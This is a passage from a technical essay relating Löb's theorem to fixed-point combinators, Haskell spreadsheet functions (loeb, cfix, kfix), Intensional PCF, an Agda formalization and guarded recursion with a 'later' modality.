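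Kavvos avoids this by letting intensional operations act only on closed code, which has no variables left to fill in, and by forbidding evaluation inside a box. He then proved that the language is *confluent*, meaning that two evaluations of the same expression in different orders can always be continued to a common result. The equations between programs are therefore consistent, in that they don't make all programs equal. In particular, `true` and `false` stay different.

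This is not logical consistency, and Intensional PCF does not have that. The language includes an evaluator, `eval`, which takes code for an A and returns an A. Its type is □A→A, axiom T. T and Löb's theorem together prove every A: necessitation turns □A→A into □(□A→A), Löb's theorem gives □A, and T gives A. The corresponding program is

```
Ω = fix z in box (eval z)
```

Ω has type □A for every type A, including types that should be empty. Running it means endlessly re-evaluating its own code. Kavvos also defines the ordinary Y combinator from `fix` and `eval`.

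The trouble comes from a small technical difference between Kavvos's language and Krishnaswami's. Kavvos allows a code variable to appear outside a quotation, so a program can open a box and run the code inside.

Kavvos expected logicians to object. He replies that PCF already has a program of every type, since it contains Y, and people still study it for what its programs compute: "it is the morphisms that matter, not the objects". This is a good reply for a programming language. His result supports the claim that Löb's formula is the type of a sensible recursion operator, but it does not give a total language in which a program of that type would count as a proof.

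Kavvos's doctoral thesis, *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), partly connects the two sides by defining fixed points of the form p = f ⌜p⌝ without specifying what a "code" is. If codes are Gödel numbers of arithmetical formulas, these fixed points give the diagonal lemma. If codes are numbers that encode computable functions, the fixed points give Kleene's theorem, and Kavvos obtains a model of Intensional PCF in which Löb's rule has that theorem as its meaning. This is probably the best evidence that the resemblance is more than notational, since one definition covers both the logician's construction and the programmer's.

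### Keeping the logic and losing the interpreter

In *Löb's Theorem*, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein (2016) make the opposite trade and work in Agda, where every program has to halt. They define a small language inside Agda, and □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X in that language. A syntax tree stores source code as structured data, and only well-formed, well-typed programs have one.

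Their shortest proof takes twelve lines. The language has function types, a box type and a single way to build a program, called `Löb`, which turns a tree for □X→X into a tree for X. It may seem that this assumes the theorem, and in a sense it does. The work is in showing that the assumption does no harm, which they do by writing an interpreter in Agda that gives every tree a meaning. Writing ⟦t⟧ for the meaning of the tree t, the important line is

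```
⟦ Löb f ⟧ = ⟦ f ⟧ (Löb f)
```

The interpreter evaluates `Löb f` by interpreting f and giving it the tree `Löb f`. This is p = f ⌜p⌝ again, and it closely resembles Piponi's definition, in which each cell's rule receives `loeb x`. But Agda accepts this line because the interpreter calls itself only on f, which is a smaller tree than `Löb f`. Here f receives the tree `Löb f` as data, whereas the `loeb x` on the right of Piponi's line is the computation in progress.

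According to Gross and colleagues, this shows that one can consistently add `Löb` to any language whose soundness has a "local" explanation, meaning that one can interpret each construction without knowing what other constructions the language contains. It doesn't show that Löb's theorem holds in every language.

As a corollary, no program in the small language can do what the Agda interpreter does and turn a tree of any type X into a value of type X. Such a program would have type □X→X for every X, including the empty type. `Löb` would turn it into a tree for a program of the empty type, and interpreting that tree in Agda would produce a value that cannot exist. So a total language that satisfies Löb's theorem has no interpreter for itself, although a stronger language may well have one for it. Kavvos's language does have an evaluator for itself, which makes Ω possible by the same argument,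 so the language is not total.

Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg's self-interpreter for Fω, a typed language in which every program halts, appears to be a counterexample to the corollary. After talking to Brown, Gross and colleagues concluded that the corollary does not apply to it because it has no separate syntax for types. Löb's theorem then takes a different form, which they could not interpret without a construction that Agda would reject. The corollary therefore applies to languages that can quote their types as well as their programs.

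A longer proof, of about a hundred lines, assumes type-level *quines* and derives the theorem instead of building it in. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and a type-level quine is a type defined in terms of its own syntax tree. A suitable type-level quine gives a type Ψ equivalent to □Ψ→X, where the box refers to the syntax tree of Ψ. This is the kind of Ψ that gelisam's program lacked, one that contains a description of itself rather than a runnable copy.

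The assumption about quines is still substantial, and the code that accompanies the paper replaces it with the weaker assumption that there is a function that adds a level of quotation to a syntax tree. The obvious way to construct a quine fails because a quine is a template with a hole that must hold another template with a hole, and so on, so its type would be infinitely long. The code avoids this by packing each template together with a description of its hole, so the outer type doesn't have to specify what the hole contains.

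In their survey of earlier formalizations, Gross and colleagues credit others with using or proving Löb's theorem, but describe Piponi's work as "a rule with the same shape as Löb's theorem". This wording seems well chosen, because `loeb` has the right type but nothing in its definition corresponds to a syntax tree.

### The 2022 exchange on LessWrong

The comparison with Y came up again in November 2022 under Critch's post *Open technical problem* on LessWrong. Critch was interested in Löb's theorem because it lets agents predict one another by reasoning, without fully simulating each other. Gross and colleagues give the example of FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot faces a copy of itself, "if there is a proof that we cooperate, then we cooperate" is true by design, so by Löb's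 theorem they cooperate.

Critch wanted a proof of Löb's theorem that more people would find intuitive. The usual proof relies on Ψ, a sentence that refers to itself. Sentences in ordinary life rarely refer to themselves, but documents often do, so he asked for a proof that refers to itself as a whole, like a quine, without using a self-referential sentence.

One commenter, probably the AI researcher Nate Soares (another participant calls him Nate), doubted that this would be any simpler. He described Löb's theorem as essentially the Y combinator with an extra level of quotation, with `f (s "s")` where Y has `f (s s)`. He thought the textbook proof looks complicated because it needs a type for s, which is Ψ and comes from the diagonal lemma, and must show that quoted functions apply properly to quoted arguments, which is axiom K. He compared asking for the theorem without this machinery to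 asking for recursion without anything like Y.

He also argued that a proof can't contain its own complete code. `Y f` evaluates to `f (Y f)`, but the two are different expressions, and an expression `e` identical to `f e` would have to be infinitely long. At most, a proof can refer to a different proof of the same conclusion. Krishnaswami's term does this, since the code that `h` receives differs from `p` by the uncancelled `unfold` and `fold`.

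Critch replied that he agreed if the machinery was the diagonal lemma. He still thought one could use the lemma to build a self-referring proof instead of the textbook's self-referring sentence. He expected the result to be longer than the usual proof but worth having for people, such as lawyers, who are used to documents that refer to themselves. When Soares asked whether he denied the analogy with Y, Critch said he would rather look for a positive result first and perhaps return to the question later. Another reader pointed out that Gross and colleagues already had a proof based on quines, and Critch answered that their proof still uses Ψ.

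So the disagreement was mainly about how to explain the theorem, and Critch never argued that the analogy was wrong. Nobody in the thread mentions Piponi or `loeb`.

### Values in cells

This view explains why a search guided by Löb's formula led Piponi to a fixed point, `loeb`. The circularity in his one-line definition has a counterpart in the proof of Löb's theorem, which is also a fixed-point construction and becomes the Y combinator when its boxes are removed. Each rule in a sheet receives the whole sheet, including its own cell, much as f receives ⌜p⌝ in p = f ⌜p⌝.

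The rules, however, receive the cells' values rather than their code. In Piponi's six-cell example, cell 3 has the rule `(!!2)*2` and cell 4 has the rule `sum . take 3`, and both evaluate to 40. No other rule can tell these two cells apart, because the sheet that `loeb` passes around contains 40 twice and neither formula. A program with access to the code could distinguish them.

Because Haskell is lazy, a cell that nobody has looked at yet is in a sense unexecuted code, but a Haskell program can't read the cell's source, and looking at the cell runs it. `eval` does the same to quoted code, and a total language satisfying Löb's theorem can't have that operation. A one-cell sheet whose rule is `(!!0)`, which looks up the cell's own value, is the list version of Kavvos's Ω and runs forever for the same reason.

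## Boxes that mean position or time

The box can mean things other than provability. In the possible-worlds models described earlier, □A at a world means that A is true at every accessible world. The worlds could be the cells of a sheet or the steps of a computation. Löb's theorem holds on some such readings, and a program of the matching type then evaluates a sheet and always finishes.

### Relative references

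The move towards position began with `cfix`, the function by David Menendez that Piponi discussed in *Comonads and reading from the future*. It uses a comonad, which is a functor for values seen from a position in a structure. Besides `fmap`, a comonad `w` has two operations:

- `extract`, of type `w a -> a`, returns the value at the current position.
- `duplicate`, of type `w a -> w (w a)`, replaces each value with the whole structure as seen from that value's position.

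Piponi makes non-empty lists into a comonad by treating the first element as the current position. Then `extract [a,b,c]` is `a`, and `duplicate [a,b,c]` is `[[a,b,c],[b,c],[c]]`. With these names, the function is

```haskell
cfix :: Comonad w => w (w a -> a) -> a
cfix d = extract d (fmap cfix (duplicate d))
```

His example is `[2*head.tail, 1+head.tail, 17]`. Here `head.tail` takes the second element of a list, so it means "the cell to my right". It's easiest to work from the right-hand end:

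- `cfix [17]` is 17.
- `cfix [1+head.tail, 17]` is 1 + 17 = 18.
- `cfix [2*head.tail, 1+head.tail, 17]` is 2 × 18 = 36.

`cfix` returns only the value at the current position, but applying it at every position gives the full list, `[36,18,17]`. `loeb` can't evaluate these rules because it passes the same list to every rule, so `head.tail` always refers to cell 1, and cell 1 becomes 1 plus itself.

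This is what Nick Frisby meant by absolute and relative references. With a comonad, as he put it, a cell can refer to "the cell to my left" without using its own number. Excel has both kinds of reference, and they behave differently when someone copies a formula down a column.

In August 2007, *Relative Spreadsheets* combined relative references with a result that is a whole sheet. Its function, `uloeb`, works on a row of cells that is infinite in both directions and has one cell in focus. The test sheet has 0 everywhere to the left of the focus, 1 at the focus, and the same rule in every cell to the right: add the two cells before this one. The result is the Fibonacci sequence. The post regrets that `uloeb` works for only one structure, and ends with a guess: "Perhaps there is some other type class lurking here." (A type class is a family of Haskell types that share certain operations.)

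### Foner's fixed point

The missing class turned out to be `ComonadApply`. Kenneth Foner, then an undergraduate at Brandeis University, used it in a spreadsheet library and in the 2015 paper. Kmett and Menendez, in *Control.Comonad*, a widely used Haskell library module, include Foner's function under the name `kfix`:

```haskell
kfix :: ComonadApply w => w (w a -> a) -> w a
kfix fs = fix (\u -> fs <@> duplicate u)
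```

Here `u` is the finished sheet. `duplicate u` fills each cell with a view of the sheet from that cell, and `<@>` applies each cell's rule to that cell's view. In *Control.Comonad.Sheet*, Foner (2014) puts the rule `cell left + 1` in the focused cell and every cell to its right, with zeros everywhere else, and the cells with the rule evaluate to 1, 2, 3 and so on.

`<@>` has type `w (a -> b) -> w a -> w b`, which is axiom K, and `duplicate` is axiom 4. So apart from the explicit `fix`, this is the repaired definition from earlier, `loeb x = mp x (dup (loeb x))`.

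It also clarifies Foner's claim that `loeb` "cheats" by relying on *functorial strength*, an operation of type `(a, f b) -> f (a, b)` that carries an outside value into a container. `loeb` uses it to carry the finished sheet into each cell. Every Haskell functor has this operation, and it leads to A→□A just as `fmap` does. `kfix` doesn't need it, since both inputs of `<@>` are already boxed.

One version of Foner's abstract says the box should be a "closed comonad", and another says it should be a "closed (semi-)comonad". "Closed" refers to `<@>`. A semi-comonad has `duplicate` but need not have `extract`.

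`extract` is axiom T, so a total language with `kfix` would have to omit it, along with Kavvos's `eval`. Haskell's `ComonadApply` includes `extract`, and `kfix` gets its recursion from `fix`, so `kfix` is no more a proof of Löb's theorem than `loeb` is. Foner's `kfix` does match axioms K and 4 better than `loeb`, and it runs faster.

### Computing each cell once

According to Foner, the new function guarantees "maximal sharing" and is asymptotically faster than `loeb` when cells depend on their surroundings. Sharing means computing a value once and keeping it. Piponi's definition doesn't do this as written, because each rule receives a new copy of `loeb x` in which no cell has a value yet. His six-cell sheet therefore takes 21 cell evaluations instead of 6.

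On larger sheets the waste can grow exponentially. Suppose cells 0 and 1 hold 1 and every later cell adds the two before it. Cell 30 alone then takes 2,692,537 evaluations, unless the compiler rearranges the code. A small change to the definition brings this down to 31:

```haskell
loeb x = xs
  where xs = fmap ($ xs) x
```

`($ xs)` is the function that applies its argument to `xs`. There is now only one finished list, which every rule receives. Once Haskell has computed a cell, it stores the value there for the other rules to use. The blog post *note to self lob and mob* (2013) defines `loeb` this way.

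The same choice arises for `fix`. In *Cute code*, a Haskell mailing-list thread, one participant compares `fix f = f (fix f)` with `fix f = let x = f x in x`. Both mean the same thing, but a typical implementation of the second can store an endless list of 2s as one piece of memory that points back to itself.

Absolute references slow `loeb` on a list even with sharing, because `(!!n)` has to walk n places from the front. If each of 1,000 cells reads the one before it, those walks total about half a million steps. A relative reference to a neighbour takes one step each time, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gain over a shared `loeb`.

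### A box for the cells a rule may read

None of these functions guarantees a value for every cell. To get that guarantee, we can apply the possible-worlds interpretation directly to a sheet. Suppose each cell has a fixed set of cells that its rule may read, and let □A at a cell mean "a value of type A for every cell that this one may read". The axioms then become conditions on which cells each cell may read.

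| Axiom | What it requires of a sheet |
|---|---|
| K | Nothing: apply each function to the argument for the same cell |
| 4 | If c may read d, and d may read e, then c may read e |
| T | Every cell may read itself |

We keep K and 4 and drop T. A rule at cell c turns values for the cells that c may read into a value for c, so it has type □A→A. The premise of Löb's theorem at c, □(□A→A), is therefore a rule for every cell that c may read, and the conclusion, □A, is a value for every one of those cells. This program gets from one to the other:

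```
loeb c rules d = rules d (loeb d rules)
```

Here d is any cell that c may read. To find d's value, the program applies d's rule to the values of the cells that d may read. By axiom 4, c may read those cells too, so `rules` includes a rule for each of them.

Each recursive call moves from a cell to one that it may read. If there is no infinite chain of these moves, the calls must end, and every cell gets a value as long as each rule finishes on its own. This is *well-founded recursion*. Löb's formula is valid in exactly those possible-worlds models that meet its two conditions, transitivity and the absence of infinite chains. If we add a cell that may read all the others, □A at that cell is the whole finished sheet.

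In this case the match between theorem and spreadsheet is exact. Löb's theorem guarantees that the sheet has values, and its proof gives a way to compute them. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) supports this reading by describing Löb's axiom as a form of "explicit induction axiom". If the cells are numbered by the whole numbers and each can refer to all cells with smaller numbers, Löb's theorem is ordinary strong induction. Piponi's factorial sheet is an example.

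Banning self-reference alone would not guarantee that every cell gets a value. Suppose a row extends endlessly to the right, and each cell's value is 1 plus the value of the next cell. If each cell may read every cell to its right, the "may read" relation is transitive and no cell reads itself, but no cell ever gets a value.

In a finite sheet, an infinite chain would have to repeat a cell, so the condition only rules out circular references. Piponi's six-cell sheet meets the condition, and its longest chain runs through cells 3, 2, 0 and 5. The sheet `[(!!1), (!!0)]` does not. Cell 0 reads cell 1, which reads cell 0, so by transitivity cell 0 reads itself. Haskell accepts this sheet because the type of `loeb` lets every rule read the whole list, but neither cell ever gets a value.

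Spreadsheet users sometimes want circular formulas. An answer to the Stack Overflow question *what else can loeb function be used for* links to a working spreadsheet for speed, time and distance, where each quantity depends on the other two. It uses `loeb` to recalculate, counts the loops, and progressively replaces formulas with the cells' current values. The answer's writer knew of no earlier working spreadsheet built on `loeb`. The solution is sensible, but the guarantee that evaluation terminates comes from the loop counter, not from `loeb`.

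### A box for the next step

Ruling out all circular references is stricter than Haskell needs. Consider a sheet with a single cell, whose value is a list:

```haskell
loeb [\x -> 1 : x!!0]
```

The cell's value is a list, 1 followed by that same list. Haskell returns an endless list of 1s because the rule produces an element before it needs anything from the cell. Whether a sheet like this works depends on when its rules need values.

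Hiroshi Nakano introduced a box in 2000 that we now write ▷ and call "later". A value of type ▷A is an A that becomes available one step from now. *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015) notes that Nakano cited Gödel–Löb provability logic as inspiration, and *Lewis meets Brouwer* (2017) says one of his motivations was the kind of fixed-point result that de Jongh and Sambin proved.

Programs with ▷ use *guarded recursion*, which has a fixed-point operator of type

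fix : (▷A→A)→A.

A recursive definition may use its own result, but only one step later. Streams, which are endless lists, can be defined this way. A stream of integers consists of an integer now and another stream later, so its type satisfies Stream ≅ Int × ▷Stream. In the definitions below, `s` is the stream being defined and has type ▷Stream.

- `fix (λs. 1 : s)` is legal and gives 1, 1, 1 and so on.
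- `fix (λs. s)` is illegal, because it needs a stream now and `s` arrives one step later.
- `fix (λs. 1 : tail s)` is illegal too. The tail of `s` arrives after two steps, and the new stream needs it after one.

In ordinary Haskell all three pass the type checker, and the last gets stuck after its first element.

We can see why guarded recursion is safe by treating a proposition as something that may hold for 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, where whatever holds for n steps also holds for fewer. ▷P always holds for 0 steps, and it holds for n+1 steps if P holds for n. If ▷P implies P, then P holds for 0 steps because ▷P does. ▷P then holds for 1 step, so P does too, and so on for every number. This proves (▷P→P)→P, which is known as *Löb induction*. The standard model of guarded recursion, the topos of trees, treats types in a similar way.

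The proposition and the program are equivalent here. *Classifying topoi in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2022) proves that a suitable later modality supports guarded recursive terms if and only if it supports Löb induction. Löb induction follows immediately from guarded recursive terms. For the converse, the proof uses Löb induction to show that there is a unique x with x = f(next x), where `next` is the map from A to ▷A.

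That map is the assumption that fails for provability, A→□A. It is harmless for ▷, because anyone who has a value now can still use it later. The reverse, ▷A→A, would allow the illegal definitions above. *Garlene* (Stepanenko, Bahr and Møgelberg, 2026), which adds guarded recursion to the proof assistant Lean, does allow a weaker step from ▷P to P. If ▷P is a theorem, it holds for every number of steps, so P does too and is also a theorem. But the implication ▷P→P is not a theorem, since ▷P is true for 0 steps even when P is false.

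Guarded recursion also allows the self-referential type Ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem. Garlene lets a type refer to itself anywhere under ▷, with no positivity check like Agda's, so the equation Ψ ≅ ▷Ψ→A has a solution.

Piponi's own definition becomes legitimate as well. Take the functor in `loeb` to be ▷. In a simplified form of Garlene's notation, his line is

```
loeb = fix μ. λx. delay ((adv x) ((adv μ) x))
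```

`delay` builds a value for the next step, and `adv`, which is allowed only inside a `delay`, opens a delayed value. The variable μ stands for `loeb` itself. The recursive call is inside `delay`, as guarded recursion requires, because `fmap` for ▷ applies its function one step later. The last `x` comes from outside the `delay`, and A→▷A permits its use inside. So both faults that readers found in Piponi's line, the strength of `fmap` and the circularity, disappear when the box means "later".

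This proves Löb's formula for ▷, but it doesn't yet give us a spreadsheet. If every rule receives the finished sheet one step later, the rule `(!!0)+(!!1)` is illegal, because addition needs both numbers now. One remedy is to let each cell hold a computation that may take several steps. Garlene's main example is such a type, `Delay A`, whose values are either an A now or another `Delay A` one step later. Ordinary formulas then work again. `[(!!1), (!!0)]` is also allowed, though each cell then holds a well-defined computation that never returns an answer. A sheet that must give a number in every cell still needs the condition on chains.

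Guarded recursion is in active use. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026), on describing datasets with probabilistic programs, presents Tali, a language whose types ensure that every recursive call is inside at least one data constructor. Tali's type system includes the rule A→▷A, so a value can always be used at a later step but never at an earlier one. In program verification, *Iris on Indirection Theory* (2026) uses Löb induction, which it describes as strong induction on a level, and guarded recursion to define what a program needs to run correctly.

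### Why the logic can't be classical

Adding A→□A to provability logic makes the box useless, yet the same principle is sound for ▷. The difference lies in the underlying logic. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*, call A→□A "Strength" and study it together with Löb's theorem. With both available, one can argue as follows:

1. Assume □A→A.
2. □(□A→A), from 1 by Strength.
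3. □A, from 2 by Löb's theorem.
4. A, from 1 and 3.

This proves (□A→A)→A, the *strong* Löb formula, which has the same shape as the type of the guarded `fix`. When A is a contradiction, ⊥, the formula becomes (□⊥→⊥)→⊥. This is the double negation of □⊥, so □⊥ follows in classical logic. K then gives □B for every B, because a contradiction implies anything.

Intuitionistic logic does not allow us to cancel the double negation. In the step model, ▷⊥ holds for 0 steps and for no larger number, so it is neither true throughout nor false throughout, and its double negation causes no problem.

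This makes Piponi's remark that provability logic is classical more important, though on its own it looked like the weaker of his reasons for caution. Piponi also assumed a functor, which brings Strength with it. Given Strength, the box can satisfy Löb's theorem without becoming trivial only if the logic is not classical.
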